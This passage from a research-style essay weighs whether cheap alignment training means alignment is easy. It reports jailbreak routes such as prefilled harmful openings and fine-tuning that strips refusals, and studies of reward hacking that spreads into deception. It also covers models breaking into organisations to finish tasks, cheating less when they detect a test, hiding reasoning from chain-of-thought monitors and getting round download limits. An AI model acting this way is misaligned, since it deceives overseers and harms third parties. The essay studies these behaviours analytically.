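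The overlap between safety and capability also affects policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the simple rules tested, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Both probabilities depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, and nobody has measured that rate. The safety compute in the paper produces knowledge that accumulates, so it is quite different from the compute used for alignment training in a single AI model's final run.

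### Alignment work before post-training

Developers can influence a model's behaviour through the text used in pretraining as well as through post-training, so alignment's share of the final run's compute could be larger than the post-training share.

The simplest method is to remove text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then fine-tuned the models on such material to test how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

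Filtering of this kind limits a model's knowledge but does little to change its goals, so some people would call it a safeguard instead of alignment. Under either label, it can raise the post-training share even though the work is done before post-training. If the developer in the worked example removed 5% of its pretraining text and didn't replace it, pretraining compute would fall by 5% and the share would rise from 4.3% to 4.5%, with no safety work added during post-training.

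Adding text to the pretraining data can change a model's behaviour more directly. Base models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including stories in which AI turns on people, and might learn to predict that AI systems will act that way. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text about AI, then measuring how often the models chose a misaligned action over an aligned one in a set of scenarios.

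The model trained on the ordinary data mixture had a misalignment score of 45%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the score to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training all of the models reduced the differences between them but did not remove them. The evidence is limited because the models are small and picking an answer to a described dilemma is easier than behaving well over a long task. Still, the added documents changed the models' choices a great deal before post-training began.

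At a frontier developer's scale, this could take a meaningful amount of compute. If documents about well-behaved AI made up 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in the worked example, training on them would take

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 9 × 10²² FLOP.

That is more than a fifth of the compute for RL with the shorter rollouts, and over a hundred times the compute for the safety examples in SFT. If the documents replaced other text, the post-training share would stay at 4.3%.

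Anthropic uses related methods between pretraining and the later stages. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have and outlines how Anthropic trains it. After pretraining, Anthropic continues next-token prediction on synthetic text, such as stories and documents about Claude. It also trains the model to predict how a well-behaved AI would act in conversations and longer tasks, and uses RL both to improve performance and to reinforce the intended character.

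Anthropic's constitution counts all of this as post-training, including training on synthetic documents, which many developers would call midtraining. A developer that used Anthropic's labels would therefore report a higher post-training share for the same training.

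## Why cheap alignment training does not show that alignment is easy

Even if developers agreed on what counts as alignment training and found that it takes 1% of their training compute, this would not show that alignment is easy. The figure could mean that a base model has already learned from its pretraining text what good conduct looks like and needs only a little more training to behave that way. Small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but some of these changes are fragile, and much of the hardest alignment work uses hardly any training compute.

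### What a thousand examples can do

The classic evidence for the encouraging explanation is *LIMA* (2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a strong base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example, two passes over 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of its pretraining compute.

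The hypothesis was hard to test, because it was unclear what "knowledge" and "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give it a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches δ. If the program can use a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

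C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples, or a small set of extra parameters. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

Their results support this for three tasks. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as 90 words of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised the 7-billion-parameter version's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

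Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, had pointed out that performance often keeps improving with much more post-training than *LIMA* used. This can be true even if a little post-training produces a large first improvement. Olmo 3 needed a program of about 1.2 million bits to get from 72.2% to 78.4%, about 275 times as long as the program that got it to 72.2%. Even the largest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried did not improve much on 78.4%. If alignment works the same way, the first large improvement in behaviour takes little post-training, but the last few percentage points take far more. Those last points matter a great deal for a model that acts millions of times a day.

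These measurements also cover something narrower than alignment. All three tasks (the third was instruction-following) have automatic scores, and none tests safety. The researchers speak of "adapting" models instead of "aligning" them to avoid confusion with AI safety. The measurements also count only the length of the finished program and leave out the work of finding it, which can be large even when the program is short.

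*Represented but misread* (2026) tests the hypothesis by intervening on models' internal states at different stages of training. It finds that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole. In some models, including Gemma 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers. So a model can still represent something it no longer uses properly.

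A base model's training data also includes a great deal about bad conduct, and a little post-training could bring out that conduct instead. Leike argues for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, but concedes in a footnote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and just as capable of acting as an agent. The small amount of compute needed for alignment training shows that a model's behaviour is easy to change, but not whether it will stay the way the developer set it.

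### Refusals a few tokens deep

Safety training can look successful while changing little more than how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 7-billion-parameter models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The researchers gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. The safety-trained models nearly always refused in the same few words. Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

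The researchers then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal and let them generate the rest.

| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama 2 base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's responses with a five-word refusal made it look almost as safe as a safety-trained model, since text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the harmful instructions requested. Training can therefore achieve a good safety score by making a few opening words more likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

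To see whether safety training does this in practice, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base versions at each point in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

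Training could remove the refusals just as easily. The researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used at most 64 examples. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the whole attack used about a ten-millionth as many tokens as the 1.8 trillion Meta had used for pretraining.

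The alignment is shallow because training rarely shows the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In SFT, the refusals people write decline from the start, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines. RLHF scores only answers the model generates itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to need to change course.

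Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first adds training examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model learns to recover. This made models more robust to several common attacks. The second protects a model during later fine-tuning by limiting how far the probabilities of the first few tokens can move.

Neither remedy obviously needs much more compute than ordinary safety training. A developer could replace its usual refusal examples with ones that recover partway through and get a noticeably more robust model with about the same compute. But developers first had to understand the fault. The researchers don't think shallow training explains every weakness. They also tested small models that are now old, so current models may well have deeper safety training. An outsider couldn't use the share of compute spent on post-training to check whether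 they do.

### How later training wears safety away

Fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems, creative writing or programming can also weaken its safeguards unintentionally, even if the data contain nothing harmful. This is puzzling, because only a small part of a model seems to matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) discusses earlier work which found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights can make its safety collapse.

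An update for an unrelated task should barely change a model along its few sensitive dimensions. A change to a model with n parameters is a vector in n-dimensional space. If d of those dimensions are sensitive, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them. With 1,000 sensitive dimensions and 7 billion parameters, that is about one part in 7 million.

The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't continue in its initial direction. The best direction for the next step changes as the parameters change, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path towards the sensitive dimensions. Under the paper's conditions, the distance moved in those dimensions early in training grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ is the strength of the bending. The damage grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by λ, which measures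 how sharply alignment deteriorates in those dimensions:

damage ∝ λ × (γt²)² = λγ²t⁴.

If the bound is tight, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by at least 16. A model could pass every safety test after a short fine-tuning run but fail after one twice as long.

The theorem covers only small changes from the starting point. For simplicity, the researchers assume a model that starts out perfectly aligned by the developer's standard, though they say their main results also hold under weaker conditions. "Damage" here means assigning less probability to the ideal answers, which is not the same as doing harm. The researchers call the fragility an intrinsic property of this kind of training, but that is too strong for tasks where the bending is absent, since their argument predicts no such damage there. The argument is still a plausible explanation of why safety can fail suddenly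 during apparently harmless training.

Repairing the damage might take very little compute. In the worked example, safety examples made up 12% of SFT, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Repeating that training after each of ten rounds of other fine-tuning would still take only 0.08% of the pretraining compute. But someone has to notice each time that the model's behaviour has deteriorated, and an outside company that fine-tunes a model for its own product may not check.

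### When more pretraining makes post-training worse

Developers can lower the post-training share by pretraining for longer, but this can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with different amounts of pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Overall, it fell to about the level of versions pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

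Pretraining a model on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion takes 30% more compute. If fine-tuning took 2% as much compute as pretraining before, the same fine-tuning now takes 1.5%. The ratio falls even though the model has become harder to adapt.

The researchers attribute the problem to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) also damaged those models more. Smaller steps reduced the damage, but could also stop a model from learning the new task properly. The different versions of OLMo came from one long run and had finished at different learning rates, which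 might have explained the OLMo result, but these small experiments rule that out.

These findings concern general performance, and safety training might not suffer in the same way. OLMo's pretraining was also unusually long for the model's size, at 3,000 tokens per parameter, though Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 1,900. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 per active parameter, so a frontier model may be far from the point where extra pretraining does harm. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that spending a lower share of compute on post-training always means the job is easier.

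### Costs outside the compute budget

Before alignment training starts, developers have to decide what behaviour they want. Zhou and colleagues said the main limitation of *LIMA* was the mental effort of constructing its 1,000 examples, which they said would be difficult to scale up. The decisions are harder for a modern agent. Its developers have to decide, for example, when it should stop and ask for permission, and what it should do if it finds evidence of fraud in a company's accounts. The amount of compute used in training doesn't show whether these decisions were good, because training on a bad decision takes just as much.

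Alignment training also requires someone to judge the model's answers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, points out that when people can check the answers, developers can find a fault, train it away and check again. If a system is smarter than its overseers, its faults may be too subtle for them to catch, and then developers can't train them away. More compute doesn't help if the reward is wrong, because the model learns the wrong thing more thoroughly.

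Leike's team has run into an early form of this problem. It spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods had nothing to improve. In a post on X in April, Leike (2026) added that most alignment research is hard to evaluate without research taste, and that people can supervise the fuzzier parts only weakly.

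The last step is to find out whether the training worked. Anthropic's main method, as of early 2026, was automated auditing. One AI agent gets a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested could prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A second AI then judges the transcript. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Auditing uses compute, but rules for counting training compute usually exclude evaluations.

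A model might do well in an audit because it has the intended values, or because it suspects it is being tested. Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to align some models without being able to evaluate the result reliably. He expects their best evidence to come from first trying the training method on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so that they can tell whether the method fixes the fault. The final run's post-training share would not include the compute used for that research.

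AI could take over some of this work. Anthropic has used AI agents as automated alignment researchers to design post-training methods for reducing common failures such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Their methods improved safety scores without reducing capability, and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Researchers already know how to measure these failures, so the agents didn't have to solve the problem of judging answers that nobody can check.

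If this approach spreads, compute figures will be even harder to interpret. Work that used to take a person six months and little compute might take agents a week and a lot of compute. Alignment's share of research compute would then rise because the work had become easier.

### Where Leike and Hubinger disagree

Both men work on alignment at Anthropic and think current models are fairly well aligned. In January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. In 2025, early models trained with a lot of RL had worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo about them, but Anthropic's later models did much better in audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was more aligned still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as aligned as Opus 4.5.

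He doesn't infer from this that aligning a superintelligence will be easy, and says it might be extremely difficult. But he argues that people don't have to do it directly. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they can trust it to do that research well. Such a model would be at about human level in a subject its overseers know well, so they could still understand its work. The model could then solve the rest of the problem if humans could have solved it.

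Hubinger, writing two months earlier, also supports using AI to automate alignment research. But he thinks the hard problems may arrive before that research is finished, or may have to be solved before anyone can trust the automated researcher. If companies are racing, there may also be too little time for it to work. He uses a scale from Chris Olah, on which alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, landing people on the Moon or settling a famous open problem in mathematics. If the only remaining work is to train away faults that people can easily detect, he considers alignment a steam-engine problem and expects developers to succeed. He thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem as hard as the Moon landing.

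His reason is that the models have not yet posed the difficult version of the problem. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which training could produce a misaligned model, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% |
| RL that brings out a bad persona | 10–15% |
| RL on long tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% |

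By late 2025 he had lowered the first to 1–5%, because larger base models still acted as text predictors and hadn't developed goals of their own. He still considered the third the most worrying, and thought developers had barely begun the kind of training it involves.

The second is the most relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Hubinger thinks that small amounts of RL mostly select a persona that the base model can already imitate. Today's bad personas tend to resemble the villainous AIs of fiction, and they are easy to detect because they write out their plans. A more capable base model could better imitate how a real superintelligent AI might behave, and training for high performance would favour those personas over the fictional ones. Some would be aligned and some not, but the misaligned ones could be much better at hiding it. Selecting a persona might still take only a small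 amount of RL, but checking which one the developer had selected might become much harder.

Hubinger restated his concern in September 2026, after a colleague resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Leike also calls the problem unsolved, and the two differ mainly over how likely it is that people and AI researchers will solve it in time.

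Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF. According to the summary of his November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

Leike and Hubinger would both expect alignment training to take little compute today, so observing this does little to settle their disagreement. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard in the long run. They put the chance of alignment training taking little compute at this stage at 90% if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard, because even in the hard case people can still check most of what models do. Observing it should then raise their probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 53%. These numbers are invented,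 but the update will be small for anyone who thinks the hard part comes later.

A small budget can also mean that a developer isn't doing enough, as the reports about OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that international coordination and a large investment in safety work could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

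## How more reinforcement learning can create misalignment

RL may cause some of the misbehaviour that alignment training then has to remove. If so, a developer that adds RL to make a model more capable also makes it harder to align, and a rising post-training share would be partly a cause of alignment difficulty.

### How a model learns to cheat

A developer can rarely reward exactly what it wants. A developer that wants a working program, for example, may only be able to check whether the program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means scoring well on the check without doing what the developer wanted. A model might read the tests and write a program that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs, or edit the tests so that any program passes.

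A model can learn to cheat even when the training algorithm works perfectly. In RLVR, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of whatever it did in the attempts that passed. If the model passes by cheating, it gets the same reward as it would for solving the problem. It then cheats slightly more often, so it is rewarded for cheating more often, and the habit can grow with each round of training.

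Occasional cheating matters most when honest success is also rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 1.5% of its attempts and passes by cheating in another 1%. Cheating then accounts for 40% of the attempts that training reinforces. On an easier problem that the model solves honestly in 25% of its attempts, the same 1% of cheating attempts would account for less than 4%.

Unfortunately, developers have good reason to train models on harder problems. The LessWrong post *We need to RL less* quotes the forum writer 1a3orn, who says that models learn most from tasks at the edge of their competence. A model would probably fail such a task on a single attempt but pass it at least once in 64 attempts.

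### When a higher score means a worse model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model trains for too long against an imperfect reward. They used InstructGPT's setup, but human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores its answers received from both that model and the large one.

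The smaller reward model's score kept rising. The true reward rose at first and then fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. To describe the curve, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers, where p is the probability that the trained model gives an answer and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward is

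R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

α sets how much the model gains early on, and β sets how quickly the reward model's faults catch up with it. The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β, so the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the peak is near 10 and the return to zero near 28:

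| Distance from the start, d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0 |
| 40 | −4.3 |

Past 28, the model is worse than it was before RL, although the score used in training says it is better than ever.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If every step takes the same compute, a developer that doubles its RL compute after reaching the peak true reward raises d from about 10 to about 20 and loses a third of that reward.

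The point at which more RL starts to reduce the true reward depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10 to 20 and raises the true reward there from 3.1 to 5.0. A developer with a slightly better reward model could therefore use twice as much RL and get a better result.

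Fresh feedback helps in a similar way. Suppose the developer divides the training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues show that the true reward increases by βd ln k. The peak also moves k times as far out, so four rounds would allow about four times as much RL before the true reward starts to fall. The extra rounds mostly require new human judgements, not compute.

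The researchers think the true reward falls mainly because training leads the language model to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers might usually be better in the reward model's training data. The reward model would then learn to favour length, and RL would push the language model towards answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

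A common safeguard in RLHF is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty only made the true reward level off earlier, as if the developer had stopped training sooner. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods without a reward model, such as DPO. With GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. That the true reward rises and then falls is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve, and forecasts far beyond the data are risky.

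There is also no comparable law for the amount of human feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset without finding one. They found only that more data helped and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Putting Claude's or GPT-6's RL compute into this formula would be a mistake. Much of the recent growth in RL uses automatic checks, and the known answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however much training changes the model. Test suites have gaps, and longer training gives a model more chances to find them, but nobody has shown that the resulting damage follows the same curve. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that the formula may break down for models that can.

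### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that cheating learned on programming tasks can spread to behaviour unrelated to programming. According to the summary of their research in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a model that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in kinds of situations that were not part of its training. If so, developers can't treat cheating on programming tests as only a quality defect.

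A possible remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in that exercise. This is meant to teach the model a trick for that exercise instead of a general willingness to break rules. Changing the instructions takes almost no compute. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *We need to RL less*, inoculation prompting can limit the damage from RLVR, but more RLVR is still expected to make models behave worse.

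The post connects reward hacking with several security incidents in the summer of 2026. In a case of reward hacking with a real victim, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answer to a task. Claude models also broke into three organisations, and in one case the model knew that its target was real. The author isn't sure that this counts as reward hacking, but blames an overwhelming drive to complete the task.

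RL is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people running the tests also made a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected that environment to the internet. It also judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

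*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related problem with a model OpenAI trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Long tasks require long rollouts, so a developer that starts training on them could see its post-training share and its alignment problems grow together, even if the extra compute did not itself cause the problems.

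Kaplan points to a more specific cause, faulty RL environments. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to 机器之心, Kaplan is concerned that intensive training can amplify a single carelessly designed reward into misaligned behaviour and a general habit of seeking high scores.

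A developer that trains a model on thousands of environments will almost inevitably include some faulty ones. If one environment in a thousand has a serious flaw, a developer with 3,000 environments has three bad ones on average and a 5% chance of having none. A developer with 30,000 has about 30. Finding them takes careful inspection, and the share of compute spent on post-training would be the same whether or not anyone had inspected the environments.

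To separate the harm RL does in general from the harm caused by particular faults, researchers need to measure how each kind of training pressure changes a model's behaviour. Qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of how RL changes models' traits, according to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait, including a misaligned one, more common during RL. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several RL pipelines.

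### Four Claude models compared

Kaplan also has some evidence that a stronger base model makes alignment training work better. Four Claude models went through the same round of post-training, and Anthropic then audited them automatically for misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 gives the scores, with the models in order of the strength of their base models:

| Model | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
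|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Fable 5.2's score is 16% lower than Haiku 5.5's. Kaplan says that several generations of Claude have shown the same tendency because more capable base models generalise better from alignment training. If he is right, replacing pretraining with RL makes alignment harder both by weakening the base model and by adding more faulty rewards for training to amplify.

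Other research makes it plausible that earlier training affects how well alignment training works. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended behaviour before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on what the documents described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by models acting as agents. But Li and colleagues changed the content of the earlier training, so their result doesn't show that a larger or more capable base model has the same effect.

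With only four models, the scores would fall in exactly this order one time in 24 if the strength of the base model made no difference and every order were equally likely. That is suggestive, but the larger models may also have differed in their training data, their response to the same RL settings, or their ability to recognise an audit. Gao and colleagues found no protective effect of size when they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better true reward, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. They compared only two models, both much weaker than any current Claude.

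More seriously, Kaplan's comparison varies the base model, not the amount of RL. Model size cancels out of the post-training share, as in the worked example. If all four models had been pretrained on the same amount of text and had generated the same number of tokens during RL, their shares would have been identical, yet their scores would still have ranged from 2.67 to 3.19. A direct test would give copies of one base model different amounts of RL and compare them with equally capable models that had more pretraining and less RL.

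Fable 5.2 had the best score, but it also showed the most evaluation awareness, as Kaplan acknowledges. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested how much this awareness can affect behaviour. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

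On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. However, Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its solutions and exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task that was not a trap. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thought that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

If Fable 5.2 recognized Anthropic's audits as tests, its score of 2.67 may make it look better aligned than it is. The other three models are still in the predicted order, but a random ordering of three models would match the prediction one time in six. The comparison therefore adds only a little support to Kaplan's argument. The evidence that RL rewards cheating when the environment allows it is much stronger.

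### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

Pachocki worries that extra pretraining could make misbehaviour harder to detect. Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their pretraining loss fell, and that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower loss goes with more ability to work without written reasoning, and asks every frontier developer to publish how the two are related in its own models.

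Better pretraining is one possible cause, and the model's architecture is another. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each token.

Kaplan accepts that the problem is real but still opposes limiting pretraining alone, partly because pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. This is convincing for monitors that watch what a model does, since a better monitor is more likely to notice an agent opening files it has no reason to open. But the argument doesn't cover plans that an agent never writes down, which no monitor can read.

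RL can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an earlier forum post, argues that when rewards depend on the final result, training favours any chain of thought that leads to a good result, whether or not the text shows how the model got there. Even if developers require the text to look logical, the model might hide useful information in it. Limiting pretraining would therefore not guarantee readable reasoning, especially if developers compensated with more RL.

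A developer that moves compute from RL to pretraining lowers its post-training share and, if Kaplan and Pachocki are both right, gets models that cheat less but are harder to monitor. Whether that makes alignment easier depends on how much the developer relied on the chain of thought to catch bad behaviour.

### Would less reinforcement learning help?

*We need to RL less* argues that developers should accept slower progress in exchange for better behaviour. It argues that tasks at the limit of a model's ability leave no room for any motive except getting a high score, and proposes training on tasks that the model passes about once in four attempts instead.

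The post quotes 1a3orn's account of Anthropic research in which repeated failure on a seemingly impossible task activated something in the model that functions like desperation, which made it more likely to cheat. A model trained mostly on tasks it usually fails may spend much of its training in that state.

The proposal doesn't depend on the model cheating more when it struggles. In the earlier calculation, the model cheated equally often on both tasks, and the easier task still cut cheating's share of reinforced attempts by about 90%. If the model does cheat more when it struggles, easier tasks would help even more.

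Some commenters doubted that anyone would accept the loss of capability. One had asked Fable how a mechanic in a video game worked. Fable found no explanation online, so it located the game, worked around a download limit, fetched 84 megabytes of decompiled code and reported exactly how the mechanic worked. Customers pay for this persistence, but it could also lead a model to bypass a limit that matters. Another commenter asked what would replace the lost capability. In the replies, the author suggested that a model that cheats less might be useful enough to make up for the loss, but was unsure.

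A passage quoted in the comments describes a more gradual process, in which models pick up fairly human behaviour by imitating text and RLVR then dilutes that behaviour at an unknown rate. It also describes Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot as badly misaligned despite having had no RL, though its misbehaviour was more human. By that account, eliminating RL would not be enough to align a model.

*We need to RL less* also suggests giving the largest model very little RL and using it for conversation and research ideas, while smaller models with heavy RL do the programming. This would keep the most capable base model from facing the strongest pressure to score well. But the programming models would be small base models with intensive RL, the combination that worries Kaplan.

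Nobody in the discussion could point to a study comparing the effects of easier and harder tasks on alignment. One commenter in the replies made up numbers to show what such a study might find. Suppose that each environment with hard tasks adds 0.0001 to a model's capability score and 0.0001 to its misalignment score, while each environment with easier tasks adds 0.00001 to capability and 0.000001 to misalignment. To raise capability by 1, a developer has two options:

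| Tasks | Environments needed | Added misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 1 |
| Easier | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The easier tasks produce a tenth of the misalignment but need ten times as many environments, and so ten times as much RL if every environment uses the same amount of compute. In the worked example, that would raise the post-training share from 4.3% to 31%, so the developer with the larger share would have the better-behaved model.

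## Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed standard of behaviour

A better measure of alignment difficulty would be the resources needed to meet a fixed standard of behaviour. The post-training share measures only how much compute a developer used, regardless of how the resulting model behaves.

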